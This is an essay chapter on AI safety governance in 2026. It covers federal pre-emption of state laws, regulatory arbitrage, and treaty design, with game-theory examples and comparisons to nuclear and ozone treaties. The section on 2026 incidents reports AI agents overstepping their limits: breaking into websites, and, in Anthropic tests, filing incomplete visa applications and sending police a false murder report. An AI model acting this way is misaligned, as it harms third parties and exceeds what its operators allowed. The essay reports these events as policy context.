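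The largest developers weakened their own pledges not long after governments lost interest in safety, as we would expect if both changes had a common cause. But this is a single swing of opinion, so it can't show whether governments and developers usually become more or less careful at the same time.

The US federal government has also tried to override state AI laws, a practice lawyers call pre-emption. The table combines steps described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

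| Date | Attempt to override state laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, as part of a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband funding from those with "onerous" AI laws | In force, but no court has ruled on the task force's challenges |
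| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that conflicting state laws give way to federal rules | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |

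None of these attempts has become law, but federal pressure can work without a statute. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had passed a House committee without dissent. The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

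Developers and investors have paid for some of the resistance. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. About $8 million of that went towards defeating Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, in a congressional primary. One of the network's funders is Greg Brockman, who signed the White House Accord for OpenAI. xAI, which has the lowest safety grade of any American developer in the index, sued Colorado over its AI law.

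People can want pre-emption without being negligent. Matt Schruers, who heads an association of technology companies, wants a consistent national standard and argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A strong national standard would be better than 50 different laws. Pre-emption becomes a problem when the national standard is weak or doesn't exist.

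### Why the states matter

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws despite the federal resistance, and Illinois did so seven months after the executive order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after Schruers' association asked him to veto it. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. Fiefia, whose bill the White House had opposed, defeated a sitting state senator that month with 69.5% of the vote.

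Having many legislatures weakens the effect of the common cause, because a good law in one large state may be enough. If developers would rather comply than leave that state's market, its law affects their models everywhere. Suppose that in the neglectful world each of five large states has only a 10% chance of passing a good law. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The same arithmetic applies in the unilateralist's curse, but here the lone actor makes everyone safer. The true chance is lower because national politics affects every state, so their decisions aren't fully independent. A federal law that overrides state laws would leave only one chance of a good law, at the federal level.

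Public opinion also differs from federal policy. Two thirds of Americans, including majorities of both parties' supporters, want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults think the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. A government that dismisses the risk is therefore ignoring its voters, which may be harder before an election.

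Some developers have asked for intervention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also helped fund Public First, which spent more than $63 million supporting candidates who favour stricter rules. That exceeds Leading the Future's reported spending, although Bores lost despite the $15 million Public First spent supporting him.

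This is the weakest evidence against a common cause. The money came largely from people connected with one of the more careful developers. A world where every developer was neglectful would have no such donors, though it would still have state legislatures and worried voters.

The American record suggests that government and developer neglect are linked, but not perfectly. The White House's record alone resembles the first mandate in the example, while the states' records make the second more plausible. But this evidence comes from a world with both careful and careless developers, so we can't use it to determine whether the chance would be above 18% in a truly neglectful world.

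### What the 2026 incidents changed

An incident can weaken the common cause of negligence, because a government doesn't have to believe AI could cause human extinction to object when an AI agent breaks into a website. Careless developers may also have more incidents, which would make regulation more likely where it is most needed. This depends on the incidents becoming public and on a small one happening before a catastrophe.

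The federal response in autumn 2026 partly fits this idea. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the break-ins, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. But the investigation may have begun before the break-ins became public, so they may not have caused it. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on consumer protection grounds, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

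Anthropic later disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests and sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. The president's Super Intelligence Force declared that companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage, but its statement specified no penalties for reporting late, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. On 17 October the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said that developers were responsible for anything their products hacked, according to MeriTalk.

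The task force's charter covers both whether reporting should become a legal duty and what harm excessive regulation might do, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The administration has therefore become more willing to investigate incidents but has not accepted a limit on development.

The November elections may matter more. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lori Trahan, the Democrat rewriting the FRONTIER Act, wants it to override only state laws weaker than its own provisions. Her version would also require audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build new models. Trahan has not released the full text,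 and her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

The election result reflected more than concern about catastrophic risk. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined two different worries. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on unease about data centres, in an election that was already going badly for Republicans. Despite the incidents, public support for more regulation rose by only six percentage points between December 2025 and October 2026.

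The elections did limit how much influence money could buy. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

Company behaviour sometimes changes faster than political will. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within weeks of the summer's incidents, before any government made them. Politics has a clearer advantage when a developer is neglectful, because voters can replace a legislature's majority in a day but can't replace a company's leaders.

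### Passing a law before it is needed

A mandate can also be protected from the common cause by its timing. If a government passes it in a careful period, it stays in force in a careless one unless somebody repeals it, whereas a company can drop a voluntary precaution whenever it wants.

In the example, the first mandate had a 70% chance of passing in the careful world and 10% in the neglectful one. Suppose careful conditions come first and then deteriorate. A law with a 70% chance of passing early and a 50% chance of surviving has a 35% chance of being in force in the neglectful world. If officials enforce it only half the time, the figure falls to 17.5%. The law still removes about 0.9 points of risk there, compared with 0.5 if a neglectful government had to pass it. Early passage is better as long as the combined chance of survival and enforcement is above about 14%.

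Europe provides some evidence that binding rules last longer than voluntary commitments. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The United States lobbied against it, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause, and the EU delayed some of the Act's requirements, but the European Commission still used the Act in 2026 to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Leading companies also signed a voluntary accord on AI and elections in 2024, but it expired that year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the next conference.

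A government can pass an AI law and then weaken it, as Colorado did. Governor Jared Polis signed a major AI law in 2024, and a year later he supported a federal ban on such laws. After xAI and the US Justice Department sued, he signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The original wasn't a worst-case measure, since it mainly addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring. However, a law against catastrophic risk could meet the same opposition.

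Officials can weaken a law just by not enforcing it, while repeal requires another law or a court ruling. Spreading enforcement among several bodies reduces this danger, since state attorneys general can sue even if a federal agency won't. Fiefia's bill would have given whistleblowers their own right to sue, which would have helped for the same reason.

The slowness of legislation is harder to overcome. If the president, whose term lasts until January 2029, vetoes a bill in the new Congress, Democrats will need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming everyone votes. Even after a law passes, it takes time to apply. Illinois' audit requirement starts about 18 months after the governor signed it, which is as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's model when developers race. If a legislature passed a similar law at the start of such a race, the first compulsory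 audits would begin as the race ended.

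## Does the same problem arise among states?

Even a law that passes in time applies only within the reach of the country that passed it. The adoption paradox arises among countries in two ways. The countries whose developers most need restraint may be the least willing to impose it, and if a country does impose it, the dangerous work may move elsewhere.

A country that hosts a leading developer gets the jobs, the taxes and perhaps a military advantage, while a worldwide catastrophe would hurt everyone. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so an American government that counted only its own citizens would ignore 24 of every 25 deaths. That 4% is still more than 300 million people, enough to justify a great deal of caution if the government believed in the risk. But fear of losing to a rival discourages caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes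 President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warns that competition between the United States and China could cause a race to the bottom in both regulation and developers' own practices.

### Four ways to escape a rule

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, or threatening to do so. An AI developer can relocate the company, train its models abroad, or withhold a product from a strict market.

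The best-documented relocation is that of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents. According to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026), Manus moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, soon after the US Treasury questioned a $75 million American investment in it. Less than six months later, it agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. The Straits Times' *What China's blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* reports that on 27 April 2026 the Chinese government barred foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to undo the sale. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that the ban forced Manus to cancel the deal and continue as an independent company.

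Many other Chinese companies have gone to Singapore. Asia Financial's *China Reviewing Meta's Purchase of AI Startup Manus* found no official count but cited an industry expert who saw 15–20% more inquiries than a year earlier. Most of these companies seem to want foreign capital, American technology and protection from tariffs, not weaker safety rules. Singapore doesn't claim the right to decide which companies come. One of its ministers said a company's home government determines whether it may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Beijing's order may discourage established companies from leaving but encourage founders to start abroad, since they would then need permission for fewer things.

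Relocation across borders therefore seems fairly common among start-ups, but there is no clear case of a frontier developer doing it. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains why an American developer would struggle to leave. Moving chips out of the country counts as an export, which the president can forbid without asking Congress. Emergency powers would also let him freeze the company's money and block the transfer of its models. Smuggling the chips out would be difficult because a frontier developer would need to move millions, and smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. If the company abandoned its American chips and started again abroad, the government could pressure manufacturers not to supply it, and any bank that does business in the United States would have to refuse it as a customer.

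This depends on the president wanting to stop the company from leaving. Redwood Research expects that he would, because officials regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The same attitude makes them reluctant to regulate, so the government most able to keep its developers from leaving may have little interest in restraining them.

Companies also commonly train models abroad, though again for reasons unrelated to safety. Chinese companies, for example, rent chips there that they aren't allowed to buy. There is no documented case of a developer moving a training run to escape a safety law. Moving would gain a developer little in Europe, because the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model.

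However, the Act may be hard to enforce against companies outside Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around the Act, notes that lawyers in Italy and South Korea have had little leverage over websites hosted in the United States. A developer with no offices, sales or assets in Europe could probably ignore a European fine.

Large developers more often withhold a product. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after launching it in the United States and Britain. In 2024 Meta kept new Llama models that could process images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Both cases mainly involved data protection. Withholding a model from the EU protects people there from its everyday faults but hardly protects them from a catastrophe, because a model that escapes its developer's control elsewhere can still reach computers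 in the EU.

Threatening to leave is easier than leaving. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. *OpenAI denies that it’s weighing a ‘last-ditch’ California exit amid regulatory pressure* (Loizos, 2025) relays a report that the company's executives had discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general was investigating its restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The attorney general later decided not to oppose the restructuring, and Altman promised to stay, according to PYMNTS. PYMNTS also reports that Texas is trying to attract AI companies with lighter rules. A threat to move from California to Texas is far more credible than a threat to move to another country, because no export control prevents the move.

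Companies can also make the threat on behalf of the whole industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage would send AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper disputes that safety rules slow developers that much, and calls the "wild west" image of Chinese AI largely a myth. China's security assessments before deployment support the latter point, although they are not designed for catastrophic risk.

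### What can move, and when does moving make things worse?

The parts of AI development differ greatly in how easily they cross a border.

| Part | How quickly it can move | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | Less than an hour | Export law and trade secrets |
| A start-up's headquarters | Weeks or months | The home government |
| Researchers | Months | Visas, families and their own wishes |
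| A training run | Weeks, if a foreign data centre has room | Few clusters are large enough |
| Data centres | Years | Chips, electricity and export licences |
| Advanced chip production | Many years | Very few companies can do it |
| Customers | They stay where they are | – |

The first row follows from simple arithmetic. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send in about 27 minutes. Rules that depend on keeping a model in one place are therefore much easier to escape than rules tied to customers, data centres or chips.

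Even when some work does move, the rule may still be worth having. Suppose it halves the risk from work that stays, while a share L of the work goes to a country where it is m times as risky as it was before the rule. Compared with the original risk, the total is now:

0.5 × (1 − L) + m × L

If the work is as risky abroad as it used to be at home, m is 1 and the total falls unless everything leaves. If it is twice as risky abroad, the rule raises the total once more than a third of the work moves. Arbitrage does the most harm when the destination is more dangerous as well as more permissive, for example because its data centres are easier to rob or its government hides accidents.

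A strict rule may do little good in a country with few leading developers, even if none of them leave. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that overly strict and broad rules in the UK could deny its citizens the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk. It still favours tailored regulation of frontier systems, because doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to respond if harm occurred.

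### Which way does competition push the rules?

Shipping rules can become very lax because a shipowner can register a vessel in a country with low fees and light regulation, a practice known as flying a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, although the owners mostly live elsewhere. But ships still have to dock, and in 1982 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones regardless of flag. Owners who want to trade in Europe therefore have to meet some of Europe's standards.

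The EU has relaxed its own AI rules. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for most high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU made these delays partly for fear of falling behind other economies and partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The law also banned AI-generated intimate images made without consent, and it left the duties on general-purpose models in force. The law is therefore a weak example of a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk.

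Governments can also directly press each other to weaken their rules. Kraus describes an American executive order of February 2025 that threatened tariffs over foreign measures that harm or discriminate against US companies. A few months later, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute and told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A small country that passes a strict AI law may worry more about American tariffs than about developers leaving.

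The opposite force is the "Brussels effect", a term from the law professor Anu Bradford for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide because they want to sell in Europe. Josephson (2024), in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, examines the American version and gives five conditions for it:

1. The jurisdiction has a large market.
2. It has the capacity to regulate.
3. It prefers strict standards.
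4. Companies can't escape the rule by moving.
5. Companies can't easily make one version of the product for the strict market and another for everyone else.

He put the chance that California's rules would spread at about 80% if they regulated training data through privacy law, but only about 20% if they relied on a numerical threshold. If his estimates are right, whether a rule spreads depends on its design as well as the size of the market behind it.

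The fifth condition helps with some worst-case measures. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities once, and protects it from theft everywhere or not at all, so a European requirement to do either benefits the whole world. Release dates can much more easily differ between markets. In the earlier example of a race for a $500 billion prize, a three-month head start was worth about $26 billion. Suppose a developer sells $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. If European law required three more months of tests before release, the developer could release elsewhere first and lose at most $2.5 billion in European sales. Market access should therefore be enough to spread documentation and routine tests, but probably not a slowdown.

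Other governments have copied the EU's topics more than its methods. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which counts the EU as a middle power, found that almost all of them address the same four functions in similar terms, though they differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. A developer that complies with one country's rules can't assume it complies with another's, which makes a single worldwide standard less likely to emerge by imitation.

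Even when states share a law, companies can seek out the states that enforce it less strictly. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", where companies develop and test systems under official supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some providers will choose whichever national sandbox seems least strict unless member states coordinate.

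### Why perfect compliance may mean little

A treaty could solve both problems by binding the host countries and leaving nowhere to move. Countries mostly keep the treaties they sign, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that this may not be encouraging. Governments choose which treaties to write and join, and they tend to choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway.

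They proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how much it changes what its members would otherwise do. In their analysis, members gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger penalties. A shallow treaty can work with almost no penalties, so its good compliance record is no evidence of whether a deep treaty could do the same.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett reached a related conclusion about which countries join. No world government can force countries to cooperate, so he looked for agreements that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In a simplified version, each of ten identical countries can take a precaution that is worth 2 units to every country, including itself. If the precaution costs 5 units, no country takes it alone, but a group of three would, because each member gains 3 × 2 − 5 = 1.

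The agreement is stable at three members. If one leaves, the other two no longer gain enough to continue, so everybody gets nothing. With four members, each would gain 3, but a member that left would gain 6 from the remaining three, so one leaves. The table shows what happens at higher costs.

| Cost of the precaution to each country | Members of the stable agreement | Total gain if all ten took the precaution | Total gain under the agreement |
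|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 150 | 45 |
| 9 | 5 | 110 | 55 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A treaty attracts every country only when there is almost nothing to gain from it. Most countries stay out when cooperation would be most valuable, and they benefit from the members' efforts without contributing. High membership, like high compliance, can therefore indicate that a treaty achieves little. A neglectful country, which puts no value on the precaution, would not join in any of these cases.

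### Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has about 190 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons. The only other UN member outside the treaty is South Sudan, which has no nuclear programme. The pattern closely resembles the adoption paradox, because the treaty doesn't bind the countries it was most important to restrain, while many of its members had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb.

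But the treaty had some effect. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. American pressure and promises of protection also helped. Some states broke the rules, and Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while members. The penalty for staying out can also be waived. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports made an exception for India, largely because the United States wanted it as a partner.

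The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did better. Every UN member has joined, including China and India, which held back until richer countries agreed to a fund to help pay for the change. Members have cut their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by about 99%, much more than the original text required. The protocol forbids members to trade those chemicals with outsiders, so a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers as more countries joined.

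Adding such a penalty to the example changes the result. The precaution again costs 5, and each outsider now loses 0.8 units of trade for every member, ignoring what the restrictions cost the members themselves. With three members, an outsider gets 3.6 by staying out and 3 by joining. With four, it gets 4.8 by staying out and 5 by joining, so it joins, and so do all the others. Even a neglectful country that never comes to believe in the risk would rather join once there are seven members, because staying out then costs it 5.6 and the precaution only 5.

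Downs and his colleagues would point out that ozone was an easy case in one respect. Chemical companies soon had substitutes, and American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States would greatly exceed the costs even if it acted alone. A developer that slows down in an AI race has no substitute for the lost time. AI is also harder to monitor. Scientists can measure ozone-destroying gases in the air, and in 2018 their measurements revealed illegal production that they later traced largely to eastern China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is not easy to count.

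### What countries have agreed about AI

International agreements on AI have so far had wide support when they required the least. According to Kraus, all 193 members of the United Nations supported the first major General Assembly resolution on AI, which is not binding. The United States was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024, but it sought exemptions for private companies, which build nearly all frontier models.

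At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding statement that about 60 countries supported, including China and France. This looks like the adoption paradox again, since the United States hosts more leading developers than any other country. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. Britain objected instead that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security. Signing was also weak evidence of a country's caution, since France had by then turned against strict rules for its own developers.

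The United States and China have made more progress with each other. On 25 September 2026, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the Chinese account uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence". The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

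The channel requires little of either country and is useful to both. If an AI agent from one country attacks a computer in the other, an early explanation could prevent retaliation. The arrangement could be what Barrett calls self-enforcing, because neither government gains much by leaving. But Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for telling each other. The channel therefore depends on a general federal reporting requirement that the United States has not yet passed.

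Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be near the limit of what the U.S.-China relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues, more hopefully, that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If that is right, American restraint would concede less to China than many officials fear.

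Before talks continued in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's version, in which Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

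The military understanding seems shallow by the standard of Downs and his colleagues, because neither army is likely to want a machine to start a war. The understanding might still restrain a government that felt it was losing ground. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", that could partly automate a nuclear strike if its leaders were dead.

Neither the dialogue nor the military understanding limits how fast anyone develops AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent as saying that competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement. But he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The US government had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the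 aims Bessent had described did not include a common rule on development.

### Making it costly to stay out

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a treaty that would work more like the Montreal Protocol. Countries would set up an International AI Organization, which would certify countries instead of companies:

1. Members agree on minimum standards for regulating advanced AI.
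2. The organisation checks whether each country has adequate rules and enforces them.
3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also ban exports of specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.
5. A country can lose its own certificate if it fails to apply the bans.

The fifth step is optional but important. Countries usually hope that others will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Here a country that fails to punish becomes a target for punishment itself, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should reassure governments that worry about foreign inspectors learning their secrets. The organisation could offer monitoring as a service to countries that can't afford their own.

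The idea has precedents in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. It also doesn't need everyone at the start. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could begin and use their trade policies to draw in the rest. In the ten-country example, that corresponds to getting from three members to four.

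Import bans would be much harder to apply to AI than to ozone-destroying chemicals. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned gas, but cannot tell by inspecting its door whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Bans on chip exports and on access to AI services look more practical. The proposal also excludes military AI, so a government could exempt a dangerous project by putting it under the defence ministry.

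The size of the outsider also matters. The example assumes ten equal countries, but if the United States stayed out, members that enforced the bans would cut themselves off from several of the best models and much of the world's chip design, and might suffer more than the United States would. Members might then lower the minimum standard until the United States was willing to join, and end up with the kind of shallow treaty that Downs and his colleagues described. Certification therefore seems better suited to stopping developers from moving to small, permissive countries than to changing a superpower's policy.

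### Could one or two countries be enough?

A broad treaty may be unnecessary because so few countries matter for frontier AI. Eight of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index come from the United States or China. The chip industry is even more concentrated. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and American companies supply essential designs, software and tools.

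This gives the United States influence far beyond its borders. It acted alone when it imposed its main chip controls on China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls on chipmaking equipment the next year. By threatening suppliers' access to American technology, the United States could in principle cut off any developer in the world that refused a safety audit.

Needing fewer countries makes agreement easier if each is reasonably willing, but it doesn't help much if the remaining countries are reluctant. If ten countries all have to agree and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance of success is about 11%. If only two have to agree, it is 64%. But if those two have the most to gain from racing, and each has only a 30% chance of agreeing, it falls to 9%, slightly lower than for the ten-country treaty.

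A single country that controlled the supply of chips and was willing to use that control could make agreement unnecessary, at least for a while. That country would probably have to be the United States, since Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on it for security and technology. So far the US has used chip controls mainly to stay ahead of China, not to make developers careful. If it did tie access to chips to safety, other countries would see the policy as another attempt to hold them back unless they believed the conditions applied to American companies too.

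The opportunity may also shrink with each new restriction, which gives China another reason to catch up. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, although he thought it was probably many years behind. The United States could therefore get more from a safety agreement while China still wants American chips, but the American lead in chips also makes an agreement seem less urgent to officials who expect to win.
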